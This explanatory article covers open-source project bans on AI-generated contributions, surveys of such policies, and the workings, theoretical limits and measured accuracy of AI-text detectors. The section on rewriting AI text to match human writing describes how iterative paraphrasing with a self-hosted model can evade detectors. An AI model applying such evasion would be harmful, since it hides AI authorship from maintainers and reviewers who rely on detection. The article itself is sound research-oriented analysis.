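# Detecting Undisclosed AI-Generated Text and Code, and What Self-Hosted, Ethically Sourced Models Mean for Bans

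## What a ban on AI-generated content forbids, and why projects adopt one

A ban on AI-generated content is a rule that a software project, publisher or online platform will refuse work that an AI system wrote. Gentoo Linux, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, has had such a rule since 14 April 2024, when its governing council approved it unanimously. Michał Górny (2024) announced the text two days later in *AI policy approved*. The rule forbids contributing any content "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". The council can revisit the ban if someone makes a case for a tool that "does not pose copyright, ethical and quality concerns". Gloor (2026), in *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?*, confirmed on 30 November 2026 that the ban was still in force.

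The three concerns come from the proposal that Górny (2024), in *RFC*, sent to Gentoo's developers that February. On copyright, Górny argued that companies train nearly all such tools on huge amounts of copyrighted material, that the legal status of the output is unclear, and that Gentoo might end up with material it has no right to use. On quality, Górny accepted that a careful contributor might get good help from AI, but argued that Gentoo cannot count on every contributor to recognise plausible nonsense. The ethical complaint was the broadest and covered the companies' disregard for copyright and for people, wasted energy, layoffs, the exploitation of IT workers, and spam.

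Górny also wanted Gentoo to be able to advertise itself as "made by real people". No AI tool could meet that goal, however its makers trained it, and the council did not include it in the clause.

The ban covers what Gentoo's contributors make, such as documentation, bug reports and ebuilds (the scripts that fetch and build each program), but not the thousands of outside programs that Gentoo packages. Gloor points out that the Linux kernel at the core of the system contains some AI code, so Gentoo users run AI code despite the ban.

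It is unclear whether any tool could meet the clause. If a contributor ran an ethically sourced model at home, meaning one trained only on data obtained in a way people accept as fair, it is not obvious which of Gentoo's concerns would remain, or how anyone at Gentoo would know the contributor had used it. The standard for quality is also unsettled. Robin Johnson, replying to the proposal, asked how good the output would have to be to answer the quality concern, and thought the best models could probably already write ebuilds with fewer rule violations than most contributors.

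After the vote, a mailing-list participant, Jérôme, suggested requiring free software, a free and fully traceable training set, training that anyone can repeat to get an identical model, labeled output, and a human who reviews that output and takes responsibility for it. These conditions are demanding, but they don't address energy or jobs.

### Language models, hosted and self-hosted

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability it assigns to a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

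$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The predictions depend on the model's parameters, or weights. A large model has billions of them. Developers set them by training the model on an enormous body of text and code, called the training data. At each step, they adjust the parameters slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the data.

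A model's parameters don't record the sources it learned from, so a contributor who gets ten lines of code from it usually cannot find out whose work shaped them. Occasionally a model also reproduces a passage of its training data almost word for word. Both are problems because many open-source projects, including Gentoo, require contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their contributions. In the thread that followed Górny's proposal, Rich Freeman argued that this certificate already dealt with copyright and that a ban added nothing. Kenton Groombridge replied that with some of these tools, contributors can hardly verify that they have that right. Groombridge's argument seems stronger, at least for models whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

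Most people use language models through a hosted service such as ChatGPT. The company keeps the model's parameters on its own machines and can keep a record of each request and answer. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. It is self-hosted when someone runs it on hardware they control, so no company sees the requests or answers. The developer of an open-weight model may still not disclose the training data, or may have taken it without permission.

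### Four kinds of rule

AI-generated content is text or code that a language model wrote, in whole or in large part. AI-assisted content is work that a person wrote while using a model for research, review, translation or small completions. The phrase "with the assistance of" in Gentoo's rule covers both.

Some bans cover a kind of output. NLnet Labs, which develops internet software, has the rule "No output of LLMs in code or documentation" (LLMs are large language models), according to a survey of such policies by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. Contributors may apparently still consult a model, provided none of the text it generates ends up in the submission.

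Bans on a way of working also cover how contributors use AI before they submit anything. The maintainers of stb, a set of small programming libraries, refuse even code that an AI has reviewed or analysed, according to the online catalogue Open Source Says No. Maintainers are the people who decide which contributions enter a project. Gentoo also has a rule of this kind, and rust-analyzer, a programming tool, has a much milder one. Its maintainers welcome AI as an aid but do not accept changes submitted by autonomous agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a whole task unsupervised.

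A ban on particular tools names products. Several projects name OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, but the maintainers of starship, a command-line utility, add "any other unsupervised autonomous agent", which makes the rule about working methods again. The broader wording is useful because lists of names go out of date quickly. Górny's proposal mentioned Google's Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini earlier that month. A contributor could also obey a list of commercial services by switching to a self-hosted model. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, covered that case by naming Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

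A disclosure rule forbids only undisclosed use of AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reports that contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must name the tool and say how much of the work it did. Maintainers disagree about what such labels are for. The Linux kernel's maintainers stopped requiring model names because they did not want to give proprietary software companies free advertising, and the maintainers of requests, a widely used Python library, tell contributors to delete any tag that credits a model as co-author.

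Everyday work often falls between these rules. If a contributor writes a paragraph in Polish and a model translates it, a literal ban on output forbids the translation because the model produced the English words, even though translation is usually thought of as assistance. In the Gentoo debate, Ulrich Mueller asked whether the translation service DeepL would be allowed and saw little copyright risk in it. Górny answered a related question about contributors with weak English who use ChatGPT and say so. He said that helping them write from scratch would take less effort than untangling the result, and that they might be unable to tell whether the text made sense. The maintainers of Directus, a data-management program, allow AI translation in written communication. The maintainers of yt-dlp, a video downloader, forbid AI for any kind of contribution, and Open Source Says No lists translations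 within that ban's scope.

Tab-completion is harder to classify because the pieces are so small. A programmer begins a line, the editor suggests an ending, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. CodeMirror's maintainers do not want code that a model wrote "either partially or fully", which on a strict reading rules out even a single completed line. Kornia's maintainers count autocomplete as AI assistance and ask contributors to declare it, but promise not to punish anyone for misjudging the boundary between assisted and generated. The disclosure rule for Godot, a game engine, normally treats changes of fewer than 15 lines as trivial. A ban can also affect people who need completion for medical reasons. Matt Jolly, who was recovering from a repetitive strain injury, told the other Gentoo developers that an outright ban would reduce Jolly's ability to contribute at all.

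A ban on AI output still allows a programmer to ask a model how a network protocol works, close the window and type the code by hand. Gentoo's wording seems to forbid this, and stb's certainly does, since contributors there may not use AI "in any way, shape, or form". QEMU's maintainers decline contributions they believe "include or derive from" AI-generated content, but it is unclear whether code written after reading a model's explanation derives from it in this sense. The maintainers of shap, a data-analysis library, instruct the model Claude to log its own involvement, and their category for this case is "Advised".

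A reader would find no wording from a model in the hand-typed code. The more a ban covers how people work, the harder it is to detect a breach from the finished work. Sam James, who supported the Gentoo ban, conceded during the debate that the project could not really enforce it.

### How common the rules are

Bans get a lot of attention relative to how many projects adopt them. Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found rules on AI in 245. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281 policies, and classified each by hand.

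| What the contributor uses AI for | Policies that forbid it | Policies that permit or encourage it | Policies with no rule on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and documentation | 42 (14.9%) | 234 (83.3%) | 5 (1.8%) |
| Comments and discussion | 78 (27.8%) | 41 (14.6%) | 162 (57.7%) |
| Issues, bug and security reports | 41 (14.6%) | 47 (16.7%) | 193 (68.7%) |

Only 15 policies (5.3%) forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Maintainers are more protective of conversation than of code, and many who accept AI-generated code still want a person to answer their questions about it. Disclosure is by far the most common of the four kinds of rule. It is required in 137 policies (48.8%), explicitly optional in 13, and not addressed in the rest. The researchers also recorded 26 refusals of autonomous agents and quote five projects that name OpenClaw. They did not separate bans on output from bans on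 ways of working, so the 42 include both.

The percentages cover only projects that have a policy, and most projects have none. Even if all 42 code bans came from the 2,000 popular projects, that would be about 2% of those projects. However, the search covered only certain files in each project, so it would have missed rules that maintainers keep on a website.

The earlier survey by Hora and Robbes covered 118 policies from 1,000 projects. It found that 78% allowed AI, 22% discouraged it, and 51% required disclosure. Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78% to 83.3% in the later survey as a sign that projects are not becoming stricter. They may be right, but the comparison is weak because the later sample is larger and was drawn differently. The first survey also counted Mastodon as discouraging AI, though its maintainers wrote only that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted work.

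*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) is the best source on the reasons behind the rules. It examines the policies and surrounding discussions of 67 projects and classifies 14 as prohibitionist. Another 40 accept AI work under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing, and 13 apply their ordinary quality standards whatever tool the contributor used. These counts can't be used to estimate how common each attitude is, because the researchers chose projects that had rules and followed links from one to the next.

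The projects that ban AI output mostly share Górny's concern about copyright. QEMU's maintainers call the legal status of AI output "ill-defined", and those of NetBSD, another operating system, presume code from a language model to be "tainted". More careful review would not resolve doubts about copyright, so these projects refuse the code before reviewing it. NetBSD does make an exception for code that its core team approves in writing beforehand. Haiku, also an operating system, bans "most" model output on the ground that the output's licence is ambiguous or incompatible. Both policies, like Gentoo's, leave some room for a model whose training data has clearer licensing.

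Other maintainers object mainly to the time that review takes. A model can produce a long, tidy-looking change in minutes, but a volunteer may need hours to discover that it does not work. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a senior developer of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers petitioned for a ban. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for security reports because the money encouraged people to invent problems. Maintainers who ban AI to save reviewers' time have little reason to ask where the training data came from.

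Yang and colleagues identified seven areas of concern, none of which covers ethical objections like Górny's about energy or layoffs. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) does cover them, sorting the policies of about 70 organisations by concern over quality, copyright and ethics, the same three concerns as Gentoo's.

Some bans cover more than code. The maintainers of MonoGame, a video game framework, refuse AI-generated art as well as code and documentation, and a free C++ programming course requires contributors to add only text and images they created themselves, according to Open Source Says No.

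Policies are also changing, with some becoming stricter and others looser. The maintainers of Meilisearch, a search engine, required disclosure when Hora and colleagues classified their policy, but by 11 November 2026 they had stopped considering AI-generated material from outside contributors. That same month Libreboot, a project that makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban with a policy of reducing AI code and allowing exceptions (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026). Debian's developers rejected a ban (Pogorelec, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, 2026). Members of the code-hosting site Codeberg voted to stop hosting software that is "mostly" AI-generated (Sneddon, *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*, 2026). Gentoo's developers have been planning to move their public copies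 and outside contributions from GitHub to Codeberg. Slashdot's *Gentoo Linux Plans Migration from GitHub* quotes their statement that this is mostly because of GitHub's continuous attempts to force its Copilot assistant on their repositories.

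## How a detector tells AI text from human text, and the limit on what it can do

A maintainer who suspects that a contributor used AI often has only the text as evidence. A detector is a program that estimates from a text alone whether a language model wrote it. It computes a score, and the person running it chooses a threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. Each threshold therefore has its own true positive rate, the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and false positive rate, the share of human texts that it flags.

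The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Researchers usually report the area under this curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Scoring how predictable the words are

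One common method relies on AI text being unusually predictable to a language model. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggests this is because a model learns from the writing of many people and so leans towards the words that people in general would use next, while an individual writer chooses words to express something particular.

Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, runs the text through a language model to get the next-token probabilities at each position. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper that extends the method, the word after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. The detector takes the logarithm of the probability of the token that is actually there. It then compares this with the average logarithm over all the tokens that the model might have picked, weighted by their probabilities. Adding up the differences over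 the whole text and dividing by the standard deviation gives the score:

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\log p(x)$ is the log probability of the text. $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that log probability when the model redraws each token while leaving the words before it unchanged.

Suppose only three tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and the weighted average is −0.90. A text gains 0.39 at this position if it contains the most likely token and loses 1.40 if it contains the least likely. One position is very weak evidence, but the differences accumulate over a passage. In tests by Bao and colleagues, AI passages typically scored around 3 and human passages around 0. Subtracting the average also helps with stock phrases, which are predictable whoever writes them.

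A program that drew every token exactly according to the scoring model's probabilities would also average about zero, because $\mu$ is the average for such draws. The method therefore seems to depend on AI text containing more of the likely tokens than those probabilities would produce. Common settings cause this, for example by excluding unlikely tokens, but someone who runs a model at home can change the settings.

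The method works best when the scoring model is the same model that wrote the text. Bao and colleagues tested passages from five open-weight models and got an average AUROC of 0.989 when each model scored its own output, and 0.968 when they used a different model as a stand-in. They had to use a stand-in for ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release the parameters, and the average for those two was 0.934. *Glimpse* addresses this problem by estimating the probabilities that a company does not disclose.

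Text from a self-hosted open-weight model is easier to check in this respect, because a maintainer can download the same model and score the text with it. But the maintainer would first have to guess which model the contributor used, and the contributor may have modified it.

An earlier detector, DetectGPT, made about a hundred slightly altered copies of each text and checked whether the alterations lowered the text's probability under a language model. Fast-DetectGPT needs only one pass through the model and cut the computing time for one set of tests from about 22 hours to 4 minutes. The detector in *FIBER* (2026) uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main signal.

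### Training a classifier on paired texts

The other common method is to train a neural network on examples of human and AI text until it can tell them apart. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the developers of one such detector, Pangram, started with human texts and had language models write a counterpart to each, which they call a mirror.

*DAMAGE* (2025) gives two examples of how to prompt for a mirror. For a customer review, the prompt specifies a review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same length. For a student essay, a model generates a title for the original and then writes a new essay under that title. Since both texts in a pair have the same topic and about the same length, the network has to learn from differences in wording.

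After a first round of training, Pangram's developers ran the classifier on a much larger pool of human texts and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI. They made mirrors of these, added both versions to the training data and trained the network again. They chose only the wrongly flagged texts because they think most examples are so easy that the network learns little from them, and because mirroring all the tens of millions of texts in the pool would have cost too much.

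A person who uses a trained classifier doesn't need to know which model might have written the text, but its developers need training examples from models that write in a similar way. According to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), trained classifiers are often almost perfect on the kind of text they learned from, but do substantially worse on text about other subjects or from other models. To measure this drop, *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) trains a classifier on, for example, abstracts from one model and then tests it on abstracts from seven models.

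The loss can be severe. Bao and colleagues tested a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from its early model GPT-2. Its average AUROC was 0.75 on text from ChatGPT and 0.57, close to guessing, on text from GPT-4.

Detector developers can't collect examples from every open-weight model and every modified copy of one. They would probably focus less on a small, ethically sourced model than on ChatGPT. But the small model's output may resemble that of better-known models closely enough for a classifier to detect it.

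Shill and Nandi (2026) show in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that the two methods respond to different things in a text. They replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT fell by between 0.17 and 0.25, depending on the scoring model, because the synonyms were less predictable than the original words. The AUROC of two trained classifiers fell by less than 0.03. Shill and Nandi argue that classifiers respond to word choice and style, which the synonyms leave mostly intact.

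### The limit on any detector

Better engineering can improve both methods, but only up to a point. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on every detector that works from the text alone. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text.

Imagine a list of all possible texts. Beside each is the probability that a person would write it, $H(x)$, and the probability that the model would, $M(x)$. For any group of texts on the list, we can add up the model's probabilities, add up the human ones and take the difference. TV is the largest difference that any group can give, which is equal to

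$$TV=\frac12\sum_x |M(x)-H(x)|$$

TV is 0 if people and the model write every text with the same probability. It is 1 if no text that a person might write could come from the model.

A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a group of texts, namely those it flags. The model's total probability for that group is the true positive rate, and the human total is the false positive rate. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed TV. If we draw the highest ROC curve that this allows and measure the area under it, we get the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues:

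$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac12+TV-\frac{TV^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.1, the upper bound on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could catch at most 11% of AI texts. Even the best possible detector may not reach 0.595. Its AUROC could be as low as 0.55, depending on how the differences are spread over the texts.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives an equivalent result for the average error. If half of all texts are AI-generated, the lowest possible error rate is $\frac12(1-TV)$, or 45% in this example. Catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts requires a much larger TV, at least 0.89.

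The reason for the limit is easiest to see in very short texts. If a person and a model both wrote "Thanks, fixed in the latest commit", no detector could tell the two apart, however much computing power it used, because the words would be identical.

### More text makes detection easier

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but consider it too pessimistic for many practical cases. They prove that if human and AI writing differ at all, a detector can tell them apart almost perfectly given enough independent samples. For example, an investigator checking whether a Twitter account belongs to a bot can look at hundreds of posts, and differences too small to be useful in one post add up.

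The proof works by counting. Suppose the TV between single sentences is 0.1. Then there is some group of sentences that AI sentences fall into 10 percentage points more often than human ones, for example 50% of the time rather than 40%. A text of 1,000 sentences would be expected to contain about 500 from this group if an AI wrote it and about 400 if a human did. A simple test flags a text when at least 45% of its sentences belong to the group. If the sentences are independent, the results are as follows.

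| Sentences in the text | AI texts flagged | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 37% |
| 100 | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The general guarantee covers any two distributions whose TV is $\delta$ for a single sample. For $n$ independent samples taken together, the distance is at least

$$TV_n\ge 1-2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000$, this is $1-2e^{-5}$, or about 0.987, and the best detector would have an AUROC above 0.99. Halving the distance quadruples the number of samples needed, which grows with $1/\delta^2$.

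Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97.

Schnell points out that the two theorems are compatible. They look contradictory partly because a TV of 0.1 can refer to different things. In the calculation that gives 0.595, it is the distance between whole texts, and length can't help because that distance already accounts for all of the text. In the calculation with 1,000 samples, it is the distance between single sentences. If the TV between whole messages is 0.1, a detector would need roughly 1,000 separate messages from the same source, according to the reply by Chakraborty and colleagues.

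### One short message

A maintainer usually has much less than that. A bug report might contain six sentences, and the first largely determines what the others will be about, so they are not independent and are probably worth fewer than six samples. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem, which covers sentences that depend on one another, requires more of them. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) adds that AI text often contains stretches that closely resemble human writing. The larger the share of these stretches, the more sentences a detector needs.

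The maintainer could also collect the contributor's earlier messages. This would help with an automated account that posts AI text all day. But the theorem assumes that all the samples have the same source, and a person might write most messages unaided and use a model for one. A new contributor has no earlier messages to collect.

Both theorems also treat human writing as a single known distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic for a university, where markers generally don't know how each student writes. If one student's natural style is a distance of only 0.05 from AI text, and the university wants no student to face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

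Garland's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these distances for individual students. The argument seems to carry over to software projects, whose maintainers receive messages from strangers with very different backgrounds. It would also hold if AI models stopped improving, because it requires only that some people already write much like the models do.

### How far apart human and AI text are

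The bound gives the best possible AUROC for a given TV, but it doesn't give the TV for today's models and writers. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, and acknowledge that measuring it for real text is extremely difficult. There are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each.

Two experiments used simplified data. In one, small networks learned to imitate artificial sequences of three tokens. The other sorted all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared the order of the groups in human and GPT-2 text. Larger models came closer to the original distribution in both experiments. These results support the general trend, but we can infer very little from them about how large the gap is for a current model.

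The gap between a working detector's true and false positive rates gives a minimum value for TV, because the gap can't be larger than TV. On one collection of stories, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's output while wrongly flagging 1% of human stories, so the TV between those stories was around 0.86 or more, allowing for sampling error. A detector's failure proves much less, as Garland explains, because the detector itself may be poor.

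*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) measures the distances between numerical representations of texts. In one dataset, the average distance was 0.30 between two AI texts, 0.47 between two human texts and 1.60 between a human text and an AI text. In a second dataset, which contained deliberately altered text, two human texts were on average further apart (0.87) than a human text and an AI text (0.79). These distances can't be converted into TV, but the gap between human and AI text seems to vary a great deal with the material.

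The model that generated the text also affects detection, and for eight of the nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested, it affected performance more than any alteration to the text did. So there is no single TV between "human text" and "AI text" to put into the formula.

Some researchers nevertheless expect the gap to close. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls detection a "transient phenomenon" that will last only until models imitate human text closely enough, and argues that such imitation is the goal of training. Chakraborty and colleagues argue, however, that a model that helps people with weak English may write better than they would, which makes its text easier to detect. They also think human writing is too varied for a model to match exactly. Their arguments seem reasonable when a contributor only wants a clear message, but are weaker when someone is trying to avoid detection.

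### Rewriting AI text to match human writing

Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, ask how quickly someone trying to avoid detection can shrink the distance between AI text and human text. This person repeatedly rewrites the AI text to bring it closer to samples of human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues had treated that distance as fixed.

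In their model, each sentence has a fixed set of acceptable phrasings that all preserve the meaning. A rewriting program picks a sentence at random and proposes another phrasing, which an acceptance rule may reject. A language model scores the complete text, and the program chooses phrasings so that, in the long run, each version $y$ appears with a probability proportional to

$$\pi(y)^{\beta}$$

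where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to that version. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the program favours predictable versions, and a $\beta$ of 0 makes all versions equally likely.

Ponde and colleagues prove that the influence of the original AI wording fades exponentially with the number of rewrites. In the simplest case, where each sentence's score doesn't depend on the others and the program accepts every proposal, the distance from the target after $k$ rewrites of an $n$-sentence text is at most $ne^{-k/n}$. A ten-sentence message would need 47 rewrites to bring that distance down to 0.1. If the program rejected half of the proposals, it would need 93.

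The target is human writing only if a single value of $\beta$ describes human writing exactly, whatever the subject. Ponde and colleagues make this strong assumption. The program can then estimate $\beta$ from $m$ human samples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. Combined with the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues, this means that if the rewriter collects ten times as many human samples, the maintainer may need roughly ten times as many messages to detect the difference.

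Ponde and colleagues also prove a version of this result without the assumption, but it requires far more data. The program must learn from human texts that express the same content as the AI text, and the number it needs grows with the number of ways to phrase that content. A ten-sentence message with five phrasings for each sentence can be written in almost 9.8 million ways, and nobody has that many human-written copies of one bug report.

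The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how close real human writing comes to the assumption about $\beta$. Shill and Nandi's tests give some reason for caution. Running texts once through DIPPER, a general paraphrasing model, raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, apparently because the paraphraser left its own recognisable style. But all nine caught fewer AI texts after paraphrasing, at a threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Paraphrasers built to evade detectors evaded them much better in other studies that Shill and Nandi cite.

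A contributor with a self-hosted model is well placed to try this kind of rewriting, because an open-weight model supplies the probabilities that the scoring step needs, and the contributor can repeat the process any number of times without a company seeing it. Most people who want help with a bug report probably wouldn't bother, and unedited AI text is the easiest kind to detect.

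## How often detectors are right, and what a flagged text proves

Researchers test the detectors on sale by running them on texts of known origin and counting the human texts wrongly flagged and the AI texts missed. These tests measure how well the detectors work, which can't be determined from the theoretical limit alone.

### Four detectors on the same texts

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and OpenAI's free GPT-2 classifier, which they call RoBERTa after the network it is built on.

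The human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 passages from résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and about the same length.

Each detector gives a text a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the results were as follows.

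| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, from the best to the worst of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed so few AI passages only because it flagged almost everything. Originality.ai rarely flagged human writing but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, but its actual false positive rate could still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human texts would flag none in a sample that size about one time in twenty.

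Jabarian and Imas also worked out the best threshold for each detector in each genre, the one with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. At these thresholds, the commercial detectors wrongly flagged the following shares of human passages.

| Genre (average length) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Restaurant reviews (133 words) | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
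| Blog posts (199 words) | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| News articles (460 words) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Résumés (790 words) | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Novels (967 words) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Misses were also most common in short reviews. The highest miss rates were 2% for Pangram, 4.5% for Originality.ai and 7% for GPTZero, all on restaurant reviews written by Gemini. These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a maintainer has no such threshold for bug reports.

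On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Originality.ai did not score some of them. Pangram has since stopped giving verdicts on texts this short. Pangram (2025) explains why using the example of "delve". The word is nearly 15 times as common in the AI writing it has collected as in the human writing, but anyone might use it in a single sentence. Much of what maintainers read, such as review comments and descriptions of small changes, is probably too short for Pangram to give a verdict.

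Detectors catch AI text less often when someone has rewritten it to avoid detection. After Jabarian and Imas put the AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and model. Originality.ai missed up to 21% and Pangram up to 5%. The tool could also damage the text. In one news article, it added a witness who was not in the AI's version.

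The study compares these four products well, but its texts are unlike most of what a software project receives. Half of the human passages come from novels, and none come from academic papers or technical documentation. The AI passages may also have been easier to spot than those a real contributor would send. For example, one of the short passages that Jabarian and Imas print is Claude Sonnet 4 declining to write a joke.

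### Tests of newer detectors

Pangram's fourth version came out in 2026. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) gives the company's own benchmark results, in which the detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts (about one in 24,000) and catches 99.66% of AI texts and 98.83% of text from 13 common rewriting tools.

Independent evidence supports the very low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. Pangram flagged two of them, or 0.01%.

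The evidence on missed AI text is less favourable. Visokay and colleagues also used RAID, a public collection of AI text mostly from models of around 2023. Their figures work out to about 87% of AI text caught, well below the company's 99.66%. The company may have tested on newer models or easier texts.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested the slightly later Pangram 4.1 on 24 public datasets. The detector caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in English. One of the researchers works at Pangram, and the team left out human texts whose origin it doubted.

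Desai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether general-purpose models can do the same job. They gave each model one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. GPT-6.1 Sol was competitive too, and cost about \$27 per thousand documents, compared with \$376 for Pangram.

A maintainer can now get a useful opinion by asking a chatbot, but accuracy varies widely between models. In a smaller sample, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled about 14% of human texts as AI. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right only 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

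A chatbot also gives reasons, which can be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a text's mention of a date before 2022 as proof that a human wrote it. When it used this argument on human drafts that an AI had reworded, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, which were about 500 words each and came from blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three detectors caught almost every AI passage written from a simple request. When the AI imitated a particular author's style, they missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

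Detectors can also fall behind when new models come out. In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that it had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released an update. Its developers can collect examples from those models but not from a model that someone has fine-tuned at home, and detectors can miss the output of such models.

Researchers measured nearly all of these false positive rates on old human texts, which they can be confident no AI wrote. The rates may not hold for people writing in 2026, who may have picked up habits from the AI text they read, and nobody can easily check how often detectors flag their work. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, but they couldn't establish which was right.

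### Technical writing, other languages and free detectors

Creanga and Dinu (2026) report in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* that a RoBERTa detector labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as AI-generated. With the threshold set high enough to remove these errors, the detector caught only 1.2% of AI texts.

This is weak evidence about detectors in general, because Creanga and Dinu tested one classifier, trained on one dataset, and their figures are hard to reconcile. They also report an AUROC of 1.000 on the same kind of abstract, which would mean that some threshold completely separates the human and AI texts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 165 human-written scientific passages in Epoch AI's test.

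In *Pangram 3.3*, Pangram's developers (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) report false positive rates of 0.02% for academic writing in English, 0.01% for Amazon's cloud documentation and 0.49% for poetry. But they warn that false positives are more likely in lists, instructions, technical manuals, text that follows a template and dense mathematics. Complete documentation pages therefore seem fairly safe from false positives, but a bug report made up of a form and a numbered list of steps may not be.

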